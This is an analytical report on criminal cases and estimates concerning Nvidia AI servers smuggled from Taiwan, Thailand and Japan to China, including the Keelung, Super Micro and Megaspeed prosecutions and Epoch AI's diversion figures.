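The group still needed somewhere in Taiwan where 130 servers could plausibly run. It allegedly chose a facility of Chief Telecom, which rents out data centre space. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for the order. The shortfall would have been large and easy to spot. A B300 server with eight GPUs draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling.

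An honest inspection should therefore have ended the sale. Prosecutors allege that the responsible Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, instead emailed senior colleagues that the checks were complete and asked them to approve the order. Super Micro then agreed to sell Flying Tiger all 130 servers. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of hiding that Flying Tiger could not afford the order and that a Chinese company was supplying the money.

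Chief Telecom's project manager, surnamed Tsai, is among the defendants. SETN describes a fictitious lease and a server room staged to look operational, which would explain why the group needed help from inside the data centre operator. Prosecutors cited by AP say some defendants also created fake websites. Chief Telecom said in June that it was cooperating with the investigation and operating normally.

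The main false statement in this scheme therefore went to the manufacturers, long before anyone presented the servers to customs. This complicates the proposal from parliament's Legal Bureau to move controls earlier in the transaction. Nvidia and Super Micro already had a fairly demanding check at an earlier stage. If the allegations are true, it failed because the people who carried it out were helping the buyer. A legal duty to check customers might make managers more careful, but the state would still be relying on the same sales staff, who have an incentive to make the sale. Using an inspector from outside the sales department, or checking the data centre's electricity contract, would have been harder to get around.

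### Three deliveries, several routes

Flying Tiger received the servers in three stages. After the first two arrived, the original buyer could not pay. Prosecutors say that a man surnamed Lu, chief executive of the Super Micro distributor Albatron Technology, then introduced a Chinese buyer. During the second stage, Lu allegedly received the details of another Chinese buyer from the head of the trading company Long Wins, who had heard about the servers from a Super Micro sales manager.

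| Stage | Servers | Alleged route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 | 50 through Indonesia; 16 directly to China | All reached Chinese buyers |
| Third | 64 | 8 through Japan and Hong Kong; 56 meant for Japan | 8 reached Chinese buyers; 56 stopped in Taiwan |

Two-thirds of the servers that arrived went through Indonesia. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) focuses more on Japan, which fits earlier Taiwanese suspicions but accounts for only eight of the 74 that arrived. If the intercepted servers are included, nearly half of the order was meant to go through Japan. The group seems to have changed its route between the second and third stages. Officials who were used to checking Indonesian consignments closely would have had little reason to suspect the last shipment.

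The 16 direct shipments are the oddest part of the case, since more than a fifth of the servers that reached China apparently went there without a detour. Taiwan had no export offence covering them, so the group may have seen little legal risk in Taiwan from shipping directly. Public accounts of the charges do not establish what the customs forms for those servers declared. If the forms named China as the destination, anyone reading them could have seen that a product under American export controls was going there. If they described the goods as something else, adding AI servers to the control list would not by itself have made customs officers open the crates.

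The paperwork for the 56 servers that never left Taiwan was contradictory. The manufacturers received end-user documents stating that the machines would stay in Taiwan, but the export papers named a company in Japan, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anyone who compared the two would have caught the contradiction at once, but Nvidia does not see export declarations, and customs officers do not ordinarily see the assurances that buyers give Nvidia. Sharing the serial numbers of servers sold for use in Taiwan would be a cheap way to connect the two sets of records.

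Prosecutors say the Chen in charge of Flying Tiger made an illicit gain of US$21,205,531 (about NT$675 million) from the 74 servers. That is about US$287,000 per server, which looks like profit rather than the full sale price. The Next Web reports that B300 servers have sold in China for about twice their US price, so a gain of this size is plausible.

### The searches of 29 June

Five weeks after the first detentions, investigators turned from the people who shipped the servers to those who supplied them. On 29 June they searched six homes and, according to prosecutors, three company premises: Albatron, Chief Telecom and Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei City. They questioned six people and, early the next morning, asked the court to detain three of them, as Wang Chao-yu (2026) reported in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*.

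Four of the six worked for Super Micro. Prosecutors were investigating them for falsifying documents and for breach of trust, according to Bloomberg's account in ChinaTechNews' *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). The Keelung District Court ordered two of them detained and released the other two on bail, on condition that they stay in Taiwan. It also detained a manager at Albatron, which confirmed this in a stock exchange filing. The sixth, who worked for Chief Telecom, was not detained.

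A Taiwanese court can detain a suspect before trial if there is strong suspicion and a further reason, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or tamper with evidence, but a detention order is not a finding of guilt. The orders show that prosecutors had persuaded a judge the case was serious, but they are little guide to whether the evidence will be enough to convict.

Prosecutors later charged two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, surnamed Lin and Wang. Lin had handled the order. According to prosecutors, Wang hinted to Lin during the second stage that he knew the servers were going to China, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the proceeds to keep him quiet. If this is true, a Super Micro employee noticed the diversion while it was happening and could have reported it before most of the servers left.

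The other two Super Micro employees questioned in June do not appear among the nine defendants.

### Super Micro's account

Super Micro disputes that there was a raid. In an open letter to customers on 1 July, it said that the authorities had confirmed it was not a target of the investigation. It also said that it had been giving them information "for several months" and had opened employees' devices and systems to investigators. The company put all four employees on leave and said that it had "zero tolerance" for breaches of the law or its own policies. The next day it said that no government agency had searched its Taiwan office. TechNews reported this denial alongside the prosecutors' list of searched premises.

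Super Micro and the investigators may be describing the same visit. Investigators with authority to search an office may call their visit a search even if the company hands over everything they request, while the company may prefer to call it cooperation. Albatron, by contrast, confirmed that investigators had searched it, according to *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens* (Constantin, 2026). The disagreement matters for Super Micro's reputation but hardly affects the case against its employees, since nobody disputes that investigators obtained material from the company.

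So far, the August charges support the claim that Super Micro was not a target. Prosecutors charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia, described both companies' internal controls as "rigorous", and treated them as victims of their own staff.

The claim of months of cooperation is harder to assess. If Super Micro had been cooperating for several months by 1 July, it would have started before the seizure in May, around the time American prosecutors charged its co-founder and two others in a separate diversion case, which the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In August the company told AP that its cooperation had led to the arrests of the two employees, who by then no longer worked there. That could well be true of the June arrests even if the case began with the coast guard. But prosecutors have not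 publicly credited the company, which is under investigation in the United States and has a strong interest in presenting itself as the source of the evidence.

### The Nvidia manager

The investigation reached Nvidia on 24 July, when investigators searched Chang's home and his desk in the company's Taipei office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee detained in Taiwan as part of chip smuggling probe*. Four days later prosecutors announced that he was in detention. They alleged that he had signed off on end-user and "know your customer" documents, which sellers keep to show they have checked a buyer's identity and business, The Next Web reported in *Taiwan detains an Nvidia employee as its chip-smuggling probe reaches the chipmaker*.

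His arrest brought the number of people in detention to seven, by SETN's count. Three people went into detention in May, followed by two Super Micro employees and the Albatron manager around the start of July, and Chang at the end of that month. Prosecutors later charged eight people over the servers. Besides the four detained after May, they were the Chief Telecom project manager, who apparently stayed out of custody, Flying Tiger's president, the head of Long Wins and the head of a customs clearance firm called Chance See International. By elimination, the last three were probably the people detained in May. If so, the order of the arrests suggests that investigators started with the seller, the middleman and the broker, then used the evidence they found to work back up the supply chain.

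Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" in the release of the B300s. They accuse him of giving evasive answers about the order and trying to shift responsibility, and have asked the court for a heavy sentence partly for that reason. A defendant might describe the same conduct as denying the charges. The obvious defence is that he passed on a false assurance without knowing it was false, because he was careless or others deceived him. He vouched for the site in an email to his superiors, but prosecutors will need messages, payments or the testimony of other defendants to prove what he believed. Press accounts of the indictment describe no payment to Chang, though they do describe one Super Micro manager agreeing to share money with another.

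The case against the Nvidia manager was the first known criminal case against an employee of the company over chip smuggling, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). When he was arrested, Nvidia called smuggling "a nonstarter". In August its spokesman said the company would help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations quickly.

### The charges of 24 August

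Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery and are seeking the maximum of five years in prison for four of them, including Chang. They could not charge anyone with exporting the servers to China without permission, because Taiwan had no such offence for these goods.

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, someone who manages another person's affairs commits breach of trust by acting against that person's interests, for gain or to do harm, and causing a loss. The offense fits a Super Micro manager who helps a customer deceive the company, but it fits less well for the head of a customs clearance firm, who did not work for either manufacturer and can be liable only for helping someone who did.

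The defence could also argue that the requirement of a loss is not met, because Super Micro sold its servers and was presumably paid for them. Prosecutors said that the defendants had increased "corporate compliance costs" and badly damaged Taiwan's international image. Higher compliance costs are at least a loss to the companies. Damage to Taiwan's image is not a loss to an employer, although it is the reason most people would give for caring about the case.

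The planned export offence would suit these facts better, because it would not depend on whether Nvidia or Super Micro had lost anything. The maximum sentence would still be five years. For the 50 servers sent through Indonesia, the alleged agreements with Chinese buyers would be strong evidence that the exporter already intended them for China. The case of the 56 stopped in Taiwan would be harder, because a court would have to decide whether goods that customs held back had been exported at all. Chang and the Chief Telecom manager exported nothing, so they would probably face charges only as accomplices or under the older laws.

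The ninth defendant, surnamed Ho, runs an electronics company called Quintai and is a friend of Lin, the Super Micro manager. In a related case, prosecutors say that Ho issued four false invoices to Lu, Albatron's chief executive, to conceal the movement of illicit proceeds, and that about NT$39.16 million (US$1.2 million) left Albatron as a result. They charged Ho, Lin and Lu with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. The act protects investors in publicly traded companies such as Albatron, whose shareholders are among the alleged victims.

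Ho and Lu have confessed and cooperated, according to Wang Chao-yu, and prosecutors asked the court to treat them leniently. Her account mentions the confessions alongside the false invoices, so it is uncertain how far Lu's also covers the server sales. If his confession does cover them, it could be the most important evidence in the trial, since prosecutors place him between the manufacturers' staff and the Chinese buyers. The court would have to consider that he has something to gain by blaming the others.

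The Chen in charge of Flying Tiger, who allegedly made the most money, was still wanted when prosecutors announced the charges, and they had not indicted him. He will not be at the trial unless the authorities find him. Convicting the defendants would punish people who helped the scheme but leave its alleged organiser free with some or all of the US$21.2 million. That would weaken the deterrent for other traders, although it might still deter sales managers, who have careers in Taiwan to lose.

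### How typical the case is

The Keelung files are valuable because they describe a method in detail. Invoices, delivery records and messages can show who approved an order, what the buyer promised and how the money moved, which trade statistics cannot. Although the allegations are unproven, they identify specific points where someone could have stopped the sale, such as during the inspection of the Chief Telecom site or when a Chinese company began paying for servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan.

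The investigations are weak evidence of how common such schemes are. Investigators cannot count shipments they never discovered, and this group was unusually exposed. Its single order for 130 servers triggered a site inspection, which required a false data centre. At least nine people, including the fugitive, were allegedly involved in the server sales, and any of them could have talked. A trader who bought six servers at a time would avoid the mandatory inspection, might need no accomplice at Nvidia or a data centre, and would be much less likely to appear in court records. The case may therefore make smuggling from Taiwan look more dependent on corrupt insiders than it usually is.

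Taiwan stopped 56 of the 130 servers in this scheme, but that share of about 40% can't be used to estimate how much diverted hardware it catches overall. The authorities intercepted one consignment after missing the earlier ones, and the share depends mostly on when they happened to intervene. In May, Bloomberg's sources knew of at least one batch that had already reached China. Three months later, prosecutors alleged that 74 servers had, so the investigators' early view of even this one scheme was probably far from complete.

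The end users are also unidentified. In September, 三立新聞網 (SETN)'s *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* named the alleged buyers as a Chinese company called Leading and a Shanghai company, 元浠 (Yuanxi). Either could have run the servers itself, rented them out or resold them. SETN also reported that investigators were looking for further accomplices and for any involvement of Chinese officials, but not that they had found such involvement. A link to the Chinese state would make the case much more serious politically.

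In mid-November SETN relayed foreign media reports that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese political figures for help after the arrests and expressed concern about the case. The Keelung prosecutors replied that they knew nothing about it.

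## Investigations outside Taiwan: other routes for Taiwan-built servers

US prosecutors in New York are pursuing a much larger case than the one in Keelung. They allege that a co-founder of Super Micro and a general manager in its Taiwan office had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, and that large numbers of them went on to China. Super Micro had assembled many of those servers in the United States but shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. In December 2026 prosecutors added allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. One man has pleaded guilty, and nobody has stood trial yet.

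### The Super Micro indictment

The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It named Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, an American who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran its business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Chang and Sun are Taiwanese citizens. All three faced charges of conspiring to break export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five for Taiwan's planned offence.

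The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company acknowledged the connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Super Micro had to approve each allocation, so the defendants and Company-1 allegedly supplied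 false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

Many of these servers were therefore not built in Taiwan, although the Nvidia chips inside them probably came from there. Some of those chips may have left Taiwan, been installed in servers in the United States, returned to Taiwan and then left again. Prosecutors describe the unmarked boxes and false records as concealment, but they do not describe the stop in Taiwan that way. It may simply have been how Super Micro supplied its Asian customers. The stop would still have helped the scheme, because a customs officer in Taiwan would have seen a large manufacturer shipping its own product to an established buyer in a country with no special restrictions.

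The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Some later accounts, such as ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), treat it as the value of what went to China, which is more than the March charges allege. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

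Prosecutors give these amounts in dollars, so the number of servers has to be estimated. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000 to $400,000, $510 million would have bought about 1,300 to 1,700 servers, at least ten times the whole Keelung order. Company-1's total purchases would be about 6,000 to 8,500 servers. The defendants also allegedly set out "thousands" of replica servers in place of the missing machines, so the number diverted was probably in the thousands too.

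### How the scheme survived inspection

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 early on. The customer generated nearly $100 million in revenue for Super Micro in the quarter to June 2024 and was at one point its 11th most profitable. Company-1's growth led Super Micro to audit it and pause shipments in October 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). The compliance team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the pause. The $510 million in alleged diversions began later that month.

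Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. When Super Micro ordered another review in August 2025, its auditors found warehouses stocked with non-working replicas. Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit.

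Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment seven months later. In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect servers that Company-1 had already received. Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled some of the same replicas and presented them again, but surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

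The false leases resemble the fictitious one in the Keelung case. In both cases, the inspectors were looking for a building and some equipment, and the people being inspected knew roughly when the inspectors would come. Replica machines can pass an inspection that consists of counting boxes and reading labels, but they would fail if the inspector picked 20 at random and asked someone to turn them on.

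The hold that BIS requested lasted, while insiders allegedly got around those that Super Micro imposed itself. This is some evidence that it helps when a government warns exporters about a particular buyer, which Taiwan's economic affairs ministry can already do without putting the buyer on the public entity list. But the ministry has to know about the buyer first, and Company-1 had been buying for more than a year before BIS stepped in.

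### Where the prosecution stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

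Sun's plea is the firmest evidence that the scheme existed, because he took part in it. It does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and can argue that Sun is saying what prosecutors want to hear. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026. It was moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed in June that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Fortune (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the company will be charged.

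Chang has not appeared in court, and US authorities still listed him as a fugitive in December. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so if he is there, American prosecutors may never try him. This is the practical argument for making such exports a crime in Taiwan. The new law would not cover Chang's alleged exports, which took place before it, but the false leases might support a forgery charge if he made them in Taiwan.

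Super Micro has cut ties with all three men. In May its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that nobody at the company was involved except those named in the indictment. In August the company said that none of its current senior leaders had known about the scheme. Keelung prosecutors charged two Super Micro sales managers three months after Liang's statement. They are accused of taking part in a different scheme, so the charges do not directly contradict him, but they make it harder to blame the problem on one co-founder and his circle.

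### The route through Thailand

Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON Corp., a little-known firm in Bangkok, and said that some of its servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, one of several customers in China. The Thai route is therefore probably the same as the one in the New York indictment, and adding their values would count the same servers twice. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of anything.

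The sources are anonymous, but import records compiled by the platform Big Trade Data support their account of OBON. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at about the time of Super Micro's pause in October 2024. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and slowed again before the August review. An unrelated importer would be unlikely to match the indictment's dates so closely. However, the records cover only servers arriving in Thailand, so they don't show how many left.

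Some of the servers may well have stayed in Thailand. OBON was behind the creation of Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that became the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner, and a person familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON was one of its server suppliers. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, who runs Siam AI and previously ran OBON, said he left OBON when he started Siam AI. He also said that Siam AI imported GPUs for its own use and was not involved in any smuggling. Bloomberg could not get a reply from OBON, whose listed telephone number no longer worked.

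Alibaba said that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers and no part in any smuggling. It also said it had never used banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers". The second denial does not cover other companies' data centres, and Alibaba rents computing power abroad, which US law generally allowed at the time. No public document shows OBON's servers reaching Alibaba, so the evidence for that link is much weaker than the evidence that Company-1 is OBON.

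The Star also reports that a Chinese company, the parent of another official Nvidia partner, told the authorities in Beijing it had bought Super Micro servers with banned Nvidia chips. A buyer's own disclosure is better evidence that such servers reach Chinese buyers than an anonymous source's account of where they went, though it does not show which route they took.

The surge in the spring of 2025 may have had another cause besides the end of Super Micro's hold. Washington was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, under a worldwide framework that the Trump administration scrapped before it took effect. If OBON's customers were rushing to beat that deadline, a similar rush could happen in Taiwan between the announcement of its own listing and the day the listing takes effect.

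Thailand is now considerably harder to use as a route. Since 19 November 2026, high-end Nvidia and AMD chips have needed individual US licences to go there, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026). A week later, the same outlet reported in *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) that Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its most advanced servers to the region. Chinese buyers therefore have more reason to look for sellers in Japan or Taiwan, where a sale for local use ordinarily needs no US licence.

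### Megaspeed and the Japanese buyer

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a replacement indictment in the same case that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) says this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

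Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors say he paid for the servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his companies to hide who was ordering them. The customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. US authorities believe Shao is in China, so he is unlikely to stand trial.

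Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the orders worked. Its newsroom produced the article with AI tools from the Justice Department's announcement and press reports. The article says Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it would not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

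Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly.

If the text messages are genuine and prosecutors are quoting them fairly, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew a company on hold was behind an order in another company's name. Such knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove in a diversion case. The messages are weaker evidence of how much hardware moved, because they show a request for 1,000 servers rather than a delivery. Public accounts of the indictment do not specify how many of those servers reached China or where Super Micro assembled them.

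Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the question. The new indictment came five days later.

The New York and Keelung cases now both involve a Japanese company allegedly used as cover for Chinese buyers, starting in 2025. Nothing public suggests that it was the same company. Japan is a useful cover because its companies have plausible reasons to buy AI servers and few exporters would question their orders. If Taiwan's economic affairs ministry keeps its apparent permit exemption for some exports to Japan, it will give up a check on a destination that has come up in both investigations.

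The Megaspeed case also shows the limits of barring buyers by name. Super Micro and Nvidia had each identified Megaspeed as a company they would not supply, yet Liaw allegedly kept taking orders for it through Shao. If a rule covered every buyer in mainland China, smugglers would gain nothing by hiding which Chinese customer was buying, but they would still have to hide that the customer was Chinese.

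### Huang's testimony and Nvidia's review of Taiwan shipments

Huang acknowledged under oath to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving Nvidia's most powerful chips abroad, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He had resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board had reinstated him less than two weeks later. His admission matters because Nvidia knows more than any outsider about who buys its chips and had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. He did not estimate the size of the trade, at least in press accounts of the hearing.

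Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that companies were using intermediaries in third countries and remote access to get around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. A few days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

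Huang argued that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of the "customer's customer's customer". This fits the Company-1 route, in which Nvidia sold to Super Micro, Super Micro sold to Company-1, and Company-1 supplied the Chinese buyers. But distance from the final buyer explains only part of the problem, because Nvidia had a chance to check for diversion in the Megaspeed and Keelung cases. Megaspeed was prominent enough for Nvidia to inspect it, and according to Fortune, Huang told the senators that Nvidia had blacklisted the company because it would not open some boxes. In Keelung, prosecutors accuse one of Nvidia's own managers of vouching for the false data centre.

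The day after the hearing, Nvidia said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they had complied with US rules. It did not say how many shipments, which buyers or which years were involved. The review does not mean that anyone broke the rules.

The phrase "in Taiwan" more naturally refers to goods that Nvidia or its partners delivered to buyers there, though it could also refer to goods leaving the island. Sales to buyers in Taiwan ordinarily need no US licence, so the obvious reason to re-examine one is doubt about whether the buyer was the real end user or whether the hardware stayed in Taiwan. The 130 servers in the Keelung case would fit that description, and Nvidia may be looking for others like them.

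If Nvidia's review finds any, they will point to resale within Taiwan, the part of the trade that the planned offence covers least well. The findings could help Taiwanese investigators by connecting particular machines to particular buyers. The economic affairs ministry said on 6 December that it was working with the United States on cases of AI servers going illegally to China through third places, but neither government has said whether it will see the review's results.

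### The routes compared

The table's last column assumes that Taiwan lists AI servers and makes the mainland a restricted region for them. The last row covers Chinese developers using hardware that stays abroad. Scott said this was happening in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

| Route | Assembly | Declared buyer | Transit | Alleged end user | Would Taiwan's planned offence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
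| Company-1 | Often the United States | Company-1, reportedly OBON in Bangkok | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Chinese customers; sources name Alibaba, which denies it | Yes, to anyone who sent servers out of Taiwan knowing they were bound for the mainland |
| Megaspeed | Not stated | A Japanese company | Not stated | Megaspeed and customers in China | Only if the servers left or passed through Taiwan |
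| Keelung | Not stated | Flying Tiger, for use in Taiwan | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; or none | Chinese companies | Yes, to the exporter; to sellers in Taiwan only if they knowingly helped |
| Remote access | Taiwan or elsewhere | A data centre operator in Southeast Asia | None after delivery | Chinese developers | Probably not |

The offence would have applied more readily to the Company-1 route than the place of assembly suggests, because it would depend on where the exporter meant the goods to go. Under the High Court's reasoning in the GIGAIPC case, a manager who sent servers from Taiwan to Bangkok for delivery to China would commit the offence in Taiwan. American prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss destinations in China for the servers, which is the evidence a Taiwanese court would need.

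The penalties could also apply to the manufacturer, whereas American prosecutors have charged individuals but not Super Micro. Super Micro would have a defence in Taiwan if its controls were sound, and Keelung prosecutors called them "rigorous". But any server maker would risk losing the right to export from Taiwan for up to a year, which would give it a reason to listen when its compliance staff objected to a lucrative customer.

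The permit requirement would probably have done less. Super Micro would have had to apply for a permit for each shipment to Company-1, and Company-1 would have signed a statement that it was the end user, as it was allegedly doing already. An official in Taipei might have asked why an obscure company in Bangkok needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers, but Super Micro's own staff asked a similar question and the company still resumed shipments.

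The offence would not apply to servers that are never in Taiwan. Super Micro could ship servers from its American factories directly to Southeast Asia, and a manager in New Taipei City could arrange the whole sale, including the onward shipment to China, without exporting anything from Taiwan.

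## Estimates and trade statistics: how much hardware reaches China, and how much through Taiwan

The American and Taiwanese criminal cases involve tens of thousands of AI chips. Researchers estimate that several hundred thousand were smuggled to China in total over 2024 and 2025, but their ranges are very wide. Nobody has measured how many went through Taiwan. The number cannot be worked out from Taiwan's export statistics, because they mix AI servers with other computers and record only the declared destination.

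### The main estimates

In an early estimate, from October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). The estimate was a judgement about which routes were feasible, and it is now out of date.

The think tank CNAS (June 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year. There is reasonable evidence for the number of sellers, since the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses part of the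 model, gives a plausible range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters can count shops, but they have to rely on the owners for sales figures, and several shops may be advertising the same stock.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward to the end of 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, published the newest and most detailed estimate, by Isabel Juniewicz, on 29 April 2026, three weeks before the Keelung seizure. She estimated the same flow in two ways, one starting with chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and the other with sales inside China. She expressed the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' speed on 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half.

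| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Per year, forecast | None | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips | Which routes smugglers could use |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Chips sold per seller |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
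| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 chips, or 663,000 H100-equivalents | 294,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Share of diversion that becomes public |

The last two estimates differ more in the assumed types of chip than in the number. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, while Zakaria assumed more H100s. For 2024, Epoch AI also assumed fewer of the older A100s than CNAS had. Investigators have since found many Blackwells in diversion cases, which supports Epoch AI's mix.

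*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is probably the same Epoch AI estimate as the 660,000 figure, before the units were converted.

The rough agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria built on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS. If the newspapers described the grey market incorrectly, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

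### How much of the trade becomes public

For the supply side of its estimate, Epoch AI listed alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI put the Super Micro case in New York at roughly 80,000 chips and the Megaspeed case at 50,000. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 Nvidia chips that the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

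Epoch AI reduced the quantities in the allegations because some of the hardware may not have reached China. A chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be elsewhere, and the New York prosecutors say that most, but not all, of the servers in their case went to China. Epoch AI then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered schemes.

Suppose 100,000 chips remain after the discount. If a quarter of all diversion becomes public, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is 400,000. At a detection rate of 10% the total is 1 million, and at 80% it is 125,000. The report's main text uses a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote puts the upper limit at 60%. The central figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These comparisons are sensible, but the rates are themselves guesses and concern different crimes.

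This method may also produce too high an estimate. A scheme that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers is surely more likely to attract prosecutors than one that buys six at a time. If most of the large schemes are already known, multiplying them by four counts large schemes that don't exist. On the other hand, the list leaves out any large scheme still under sealed investigation.

The supply-side estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the sales-side estimate about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, closer to the sales-side figure even though Epoch AI gave the supply side more weight. This happened because the combined estimate averages thousands of random draws from two lopsided distributions, and a few very high values pull the result up. I would not read much into the difference between 530,000 and 660,000.

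Smuggled hardware's share of China's computing power depends on whether one counts the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly a third of what is physically in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including rented capacity, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is about a quarter of that total, and Zakaria's is about a sixth.

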